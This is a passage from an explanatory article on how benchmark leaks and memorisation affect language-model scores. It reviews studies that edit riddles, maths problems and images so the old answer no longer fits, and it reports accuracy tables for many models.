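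Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that none of this matters if developers cover every common task in training. They reply that developers should then say the scores measure that coverage, and that filling gaps between known examples may still differ from handling a truly new problem. The objection has more force for programming than for lateral thinking puzzles, which are meant to test how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

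### BRAINTEASER's variants after publication

BRAINTEASER's variants were new when Jiang and colleagues tested the first models in 2023. Contestants received most of them, with answers, during a practice phase that began that September. On 31 January 2024, Jiang announced the release of the rest, including the test answers. The file is password-protected, but Jiang's post included the password, "brainteaser". The password may keep crawlers out, but people can still copy the contents elsewhere.

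*2choice neww*, a page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists many of the word puzzles and their answers in plain text, with the semantic and context variants labelled. The puzzle about the part of London in France is followed directly by its variant about Korea and China. A model trained on this page could answer both from memory.

These variants are probably in training corpora, but nobody seems to have searched one to confirm it. Even so, scores from models trained after January 2024 are much weaker evidence about recall than scores from 2023. If the form gap narrows from one generation of models to the next, the newer models may reason better, or they may have been trained on the variants.

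Some context variants may have been in models' training data from the start. One on the Hugging Face page is a riddle about what type of jam nobody likes, and the answer is a traffic jam. Another of the benchmark's puzzles, about the world's largest jam, has the same answer. Ghashami (2024) asked about the licence in *is the dataset available for commercial use?*, and Jiang replied that the puzzles were "folk knowledge" found on many websites. GPT-4, which drafted the context variants, was presumably trained on much of the same folklore and could have reproduced an old joke as a new puzzle.

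### Private and fresh variants

The simplest remedy is to keep the variants private, as the SemEval organisers did with the test answers until the contest ended. The drawback was that the test had only 120 questions, and Jiang and colleagues warn that with so many systems, some were likely to score well by chance. If 48 systems each had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent mistakes, the expected top score would be about 96%.

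Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues discovered the damaged semantic variants only after the organisers released the answers. A private question is also no longer entirely private once an evaluator sends it to a commercial model, because the company that runs the model receives it.

Yang and colleagues recommend using new questions for each test, as weekly programming contests do. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest benchmarks that draw questions at random from a growing pool. Evaluators would have to check how the difficulty changed with each new set. They would also have to pay people to write or correct the variants, since the automatically generated ones in the RISCORE experiments were often poor.

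Neither remedy helps if a model has learned the trick behind the questions. In the MuSR experiments, the other half of the benchmark was effectively new to the models, yet accuracy on it still rose by more than 20 points. A new context variant of an old riddle would have the same weakness. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, on which models score well above chance. For BRAINTEASER, the control would be a second set of lateral thinking puzzles with different tricks, and people would have to invent both the tricks and the stories.

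## Edits that keep the wording and change the right answer

A model that has learned a puzzle's trick can still pass its context variant. To catch such a model, some researchers keep nearly all of the familiar wording but change a detail so that the old answer is wrong. A model that relies on recall should then give a different answer from one that reasons, and the wrong answer may show how the model reached it.

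Suppose the question is how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Monday. Monday is the day after Sunday, so there is nothing to explain. Of the four idealised solvers, only the reasoner would reliably notice this. The answer solver and the trick solver would say that the horse is named after a day of the week, as in the original riddle.

Edits that change the answer can test different things. If an edit changes a number but the same method still works, it exposes only a memorised answer. If it removes the trick or makes the usual method fail, it can also expose a model that applies a learned method without checking whether it fits.

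### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues took 30 popular riddles from the internet and wrote a matching version of each with the trick removed. In one original, the reader must choose the safest of three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is safest because the lion has starved to death. In the altered version, the first door leads to "a room of nothing" and the lion hasn't eaten for three days, so the first door is safest.

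Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The researchers presented the questions as word problems and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer was correct and whether it relied on a trick or took the question at face value. A human coder checked 240 of the responses and mostly agreed with the model's judgments. The researchers also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University, and each adult answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper.

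The table shows accuracy in per cent, along with the share of the real riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening 40%:

| | Riddles completed | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
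| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| All nine models | | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Models did much better on the real riddles, while people did much better on the altered ones. Of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from using a trick the question didn't call for. People's mistakes on the real riddles were less uniform, and 57.6% came from reading the question literally.

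The averages obscure a large difference between the two models that had memorised the most riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each complete 43% of them, but Opus lost 63 points on the altered versions and Gemini lost only 10. A model that has memorised a riddle can evidently still answer an altered version correctly.

### Remembered riddles and expected tricks

A model that uses a trick the question doesn't call for may not be remembering the original answer. It might have learned that questions like these usually have a trick, and looked for one even in a riddle it had never seen. The judge recorded the type of reasoning, not whether the answer repeated the original's.

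Fascendini and colleagues looked for an effect of memory by comparing how closely each model could reproduce a riddle with how well it answered the real and altered forms of that riddle. Better recall went with higher accuracy on the real form (an odds ratio of 1.43 per standard deviation of the recall score) and lower accuracy on the altered form (0.76). An increase of one standard deviation would raise accuracy on a real riddle from 85% to about 89%, and lower accuracy on an altered one from 50% to about 43%.

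The most persuasive finding in the study is that the recall score relates to accuracy in opposite directions on the two forms. If the score only reflected general ability, models with higher scores should be more accurate on both. A context variant can't provide this kind of evidence, because failure could simply mean that the new setting was harder.

But the effect is too small to account for most of the 34-point gap between the two forms. Verbatim completion may fail to detect many memorised answers. The best-memorised riddles may also look the most like riddles, in which case models would be most likely to treat their altered forms as trick questions. Memorisation of particular riddles probably contributes to the errors, but a general tendency to treat questions as tricks could contribute as much or more.

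### Questions with several good answers

The researchers had planned to accept one answer per question, but after seeing the responses they found that some other answers also worked, so their main results accept these too. The models' drop and the reversed human pattern appear under both scoring rules. The choice of rule still matters for people, whose accuracy on the real riddles is only 36.7% when just the planned answers count.

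Neither rule is ideal. On the altered cowboy question, the looser rule accepts the answer that the horse is named Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, so a model could get credit for repeating the old trick. The published rates imply that accepted answers of this kind made up about 5% of all answers to the altered riddles.

The looser rule still rejects some answers that seem defensible. In one altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish, and one of the fathers says that this is enough for one each. The only accepted answer is that there were four people. The traditional answer of three people (a grandfather, a father and a son) also fits, with one fish left over. Another question asks when Christmas ends. The answer key gives December 25, but someone who counts the twelve days of Christmas would give a date in January.

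Some of the human results also suggest that not all the altered questions were clear. People got 19.5% of them wrong but used a trick on only 11.6%, so at least two-fifths of their errors had some other cause. The researchers also classify the main answers to five of the 30 "real" riddles as literal, such as a kitten for something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one.

One remedy is to rewrite open riddles so that only one answer fits. The annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) did this by asking the model to choose between two options, compare likelihoods, or name a person or thing. They then tried the questions on the models they planned to test and looked for loopholes. However, revising a question in response to a model's answers could also make it easier or harder for that model.

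### Misprints and reasonable expectations

Expecting a trick may be sensible, because nearly every question of this form on the internet has one, and people rarely ask how something is possible when it obviously is. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that this may be statistically rational, but argue that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick.

That reply is a fair criticism of the models' reasoning, but it doesn't show that they were reciting memorised answers, since a sensible expectation about riddles would produce many of the same errors. The reply is also weaker for the cowboy question, which is odd enough to make anyone suspect a catch, than for the lion question, where choosing the lion's door after three days is a mistake on any reading.

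Models may also treat the change as a misprint and answer the original question. Yan, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) with RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark of 158 pairs of short text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Most come from puzzle collections and children's exercises. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

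The models averaged 52 points lower on the altered text problems than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 86.5% to 22.7%. Yan and colleagues then told the models that the problems contained no errors and should be read literally. This raised accuracy on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average, though o1 gained 11. Correcting supposed misprints therefore explains some of the errors, but apparently not most of them.

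The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original questions from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they might dispute the definition of fairness.

The altered problems included 32 text problems with no solution, such as finding a ball of different weight with an inaccurate balance. No model recognised more than 15% of these as unsolvable. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58% when it was given the literal-reading instruction and one worked example of an unsolvable problem. It could apparently recognise many such problems but seldom did so unprompted, much like Gick and Holyoak's students before they received a hint.

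RoR-Bench probably exaggerates the score gap between original and altered problems. The researchers chose originals that leading models already answered well and required each altered version to have an entirely different solution, so a model would tend to score lower on the altered problems even without memorisation. The main results also don't count how often a wrong answer matched the original's answer. An answer that the cars meet after 2.3 hours probably comes from the familiar method, but a low score alone could come from other mistakes.

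### New numbers and new methods

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, each in two ways. Both edits stay close to the original wording but change the answer. The original method still works after the "simple" edit but fails after the "hard" one.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the 18 models. MetaMath-13B has two rows because its results depend heavily on whether a problem came from MATH's official training set or its test set.

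| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B, training set | 32.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| MetaMath-13B, test set | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

MetaMath solved 32.3% of the problems from the training set and 5.2% of those from the test set, presumably because its developers had trained it on the training set. This advantage disappeared after the simple edits. But in the CleanScore experiments, the effect of the leaks mostly remained after rewording, because the answers stayed the same.

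The strongest models' scores barely changed on the simple edits, so there is little sign that they depended on stored answers. Their drop of 14 to 16 points on the hard edits is more difficult to interpret, because annotators often made the new problem harder as well as different, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or choosing numbers too large for trial and error. A model with no memory of the originals would probably lose points too.

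Huang and colleagues therefore checked how many of the wrong answers matched the original problem's answer. For most models, fewer than 10% did. The share was higher for o1-mini and two Gemini models on the hard edits, but close reading suggested that these models had usually misread the changed condition rather than recited the old solution.

In one original problem, the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. The edited problem puts the three in a specific order and requires the second to sit next to both of the others, which changes the answer to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the old condition and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and only about three of its ten errors followed this pattern.

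In another edited problem, o1-mini correctly found that the equation had the solutions 10 and 13. The problem asked for only the smallest solution, but in 5 of 20 attempts the model gave both, as the original problem had required. A multiple-choice score would show only that the answer was wrong, or would hide the error if the model had to choose a single number.

From 20 errors by each model, the researchers estimated that this broader kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight cases) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five cases). All of these cases came from problems where the model had solved an easier version. The samples are too small for a precise estimate, and someone has to judge whether a model missed a condition because of memorisation or an ordinary mistake.

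The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the hard edits, this fixed 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' previous errors, but it also introduced new errors equal to 18% to 40% of the previous total. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. Still, an old solution can both help with the mathematics and mislead, so a model's average score on the edited problems could stay about the same even if it had seen the originals.

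### Models known to have seen the answers

None of these studies could establish which questions a released model had seen. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, checked the method on models they had contaminated themselves. The models answer multiple-choice questions about images, and the edit changes the image but not the question. In one example, the original image shows a road sign with a speed limit of 35, and the edited image shows the same road with a different limit.

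To make the pictures, the researchers picked a new correct option at random. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of a scene in which that option would be right, and an image generator redrew the picture while keeping its outlines. The researchers discarded every picture that didn't clearly support the new answer, which left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar.

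The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMStar for two models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the test questions:

| Model | Passes through the test | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | One | 41.8 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Three | 50.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three | 99.0 | 56.0 |

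The clean models did better on the altered pictures, which often show the crucial detail more clearly, but the contaminated models did worse. Extra difficulty therefore can't explain the contaminated models' drop.

The method also detected leaks of paraphrased questions. After three passes of training on reworded RealWorldQA questions, one version of LLaVA scored 59.1% on the original pictures and 38.9% on the altered ones. A semantic variant of the benchmark could easily miss such a leak.

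Memorisation may not be the only cause of the drop. One pass of fine-tuning raised LLaVA's score on the original MMStar pictures by only 4 points but cut its score on the altered ones by 36. So small a gain seems unlikely to explain so large a loss by itself. The training may also have made the model rely less on the pictures. A copy trained for the same time on unrelated questions would show how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

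A further test with pairs of real photographs avoids the problem of easier pictures. The clean LLaVA model scored about 66% on each half of the pairs. After three training passes through one half, it scored 98.6% on that half and 53.1% on the other. This loss of only about 13 points on the other half may be closer to the interference to expect when both versions are equally difficult.

Park and colleagues treat any drop in performance from the original pictures to the altered ones as a sign of contamination, and say that the test needs no clean model for comparison. But the test works only if the altered questions are no harder than the originals, and they used clean models to establish this. Anyone who applies the test to a new benchmark would have to check this again.

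They also simulated a leak during earlier training, which gave a much weaker signal. They mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 instruction examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture once. The resulting model scored 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the altered ones, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The clean model had scored 52.1% on the originals, so this leak hadn't inflated the benchmark score.

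The researchers also found a few cases where a contaminated model answered both versions correctly because the new picture no longer looked much like the old one. An answer-changing edit has to resemble the original closely enough to trigger the memorised answer, and context variants usually don't resemble it that closely.

### Answers that repeat the original

A wrong answer to an edited question is a more direct sign of recall if it exactly matches the original question's correct answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for such matches in school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each version, they chose problems that it had solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing out its reasoning, since either recall or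 rapid internal calculation could explain those answers.

They then made two versions of each problem. One paraphrases it and keeps the answer, and the other changes a single number so that the answer should change. The table gives the English results in per cent, with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Paraphrase solved, without | Paraphrase solved, with | Old answer after new number, without | Old answer after new number, with |
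|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70 | 100 | 31 | 25 |
| 14 billion | 86 | 100 | 27 | 16 |
| 32 billion | 81 | 99 | 32 | 20 |

Paraphrasing a problem and changing a number in it are useful together because the two tests miss different things. Liu and colleagues take success on the paraphrases as evidence of real reasoning, but a model can often still recall a memorised answer after the question is reworded. Changing the number is the better test. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they still gave the old answer to about 30% of the edited English problems. The rate was often similar in other languages, though it reached 51% for the smallest model in Japanese.

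These rates overstate recall. About 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged by mistake, so even a perfect solver would sometimes give the original answer. The models also had ten attempts at each problem, and a single match appears to have been enough to count. The 14-billion-parameter model's rate of 16% with written reasoning is not far above what the faulty edits alone would produce.

The researchers conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers. The match rates can't establish that, because an answer that differs from the old one may also be wrong. To support the conclusion, the researchers would need to report how often the models gave the new correct answer.

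Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on edited problems in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They collected 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks, wrote five paraphrases of each, and made five versions with new numbers for the 346 problems that allowed it. A model had to write a short program, and the researchers graded the program's output.

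Across 16 set-ups of nine models, accuracy hardly changed with either kind of rewriting. The researchers then checked whether wrong answers to the new versions repeated the textbook answer. They counted a problem as leaked only if at least two models repeated that answer and also solved the original. Twelve problems met this standard, and excluding every problem with any suspicious match barely changed the results.

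That is good evidence that stored answers gave no large advantage on this benchmark, though an advantage below about 2 points could have gone undetected. The result may not apply to other formats. A model that has to write a program must set out the method, and the program then does the arithmetic with the new numbers. The same models might repeat stored answers more often if asked for only a number.

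Ran and colleagues also wrote 67 "traps", each of which changes one condition of a textbook problem so that the usual method gives a specific wrong answer, which they calculated in advance. A model counted as caught only if every number it returned was within 2% of the prediction, to distinguish the expected mistake from other errors. In the clearest case, seven of the nine set-ups they tested returned exactly the predicted values.

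The failure rate on traps whose original problem the model had solved ranged from 36% for the weakest set-up to 3% for the strongest. The 3% may understate how often the best models fail, because the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. GPT-5.5 had also proposed 62 of the 67 traps and was one of the models tested. Together, the numerical edits and the traps show that these models seldom repeated a textbook's answer but sometimes repeated its method where it no longer applied.

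### Extended thinking

Fascendini and colleagues collected no responses with extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They also asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for reasoning in the answer itself. This is the study's most important limitation as a guide to current models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with thinking on or with newer models.

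In earlier tests, models that reasoned at length still failed on altered problems. In RoR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% on the altered text problems without extended thinking and 25.1% with it, even though thinking slightly improved its score on the originals. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes cases in which OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B, both designed to reason at length, fell back on the familiar solution to competition problems and classic puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, that had been subtly changed.

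Later studies found better results with reasoning. Written reasoning made the DeepSeek models repeat fewer old answers in nearly every language, and turning reasoning on reduced the trap failure rate for every model that Ran and colleagues tested with and without it.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 questions with misleading cues, provides the closest evidence for the models in the riddle study. One question is whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Each gain is only nine or ten answers out of 300, and both models did worse on some types of question with extended thinking. Tang wrote new trap questions instead of altering known puzzles, so the models had no particular riddle to recall.

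Reasoning step by step would probably narrow the gap between real and altered riddles, since a model that writes out "Sunday plus one night is Monday" could detect that nothing needs explaining. The size of the effect is hard to guess from these results.

### Recall that an edit doesn't reveal

An answer-changing edit reveals recall only when the model still gives the remembered answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and may well have recalled their answers, but it usually changed its answer when the original no longer fitted. Its 86% score on the altered riddles is evidence of careful reading, but it doesn't show that Gemini worked out the answers to the original riddles. It could have remembered those answers and checked them, which is much easier than finding them.

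For the same reason, the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much recall inflated the first. Opus, which dropped 63 points, might have solved some of the real riddles without having seen them before, and then looked for similar tricks in the altered ones. A context variant is more relevant to measuring recall because it still requires the solver to find the unusual interpretation, whereas a riddle without its trick no longer tests lateral thinking.

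Published edits can leak into training data like any other questions. Fascendini and colleagues printed all 30 pairs with their answers, and suggest training models on similar examples to see whether they become more flexible. A model trained this way might instead learn that questions resembling famous riddles usually have plain answers. Testing both the original and edited riddles partly guards against this, since a model that treated every riddle as edited would get the originals wrong.
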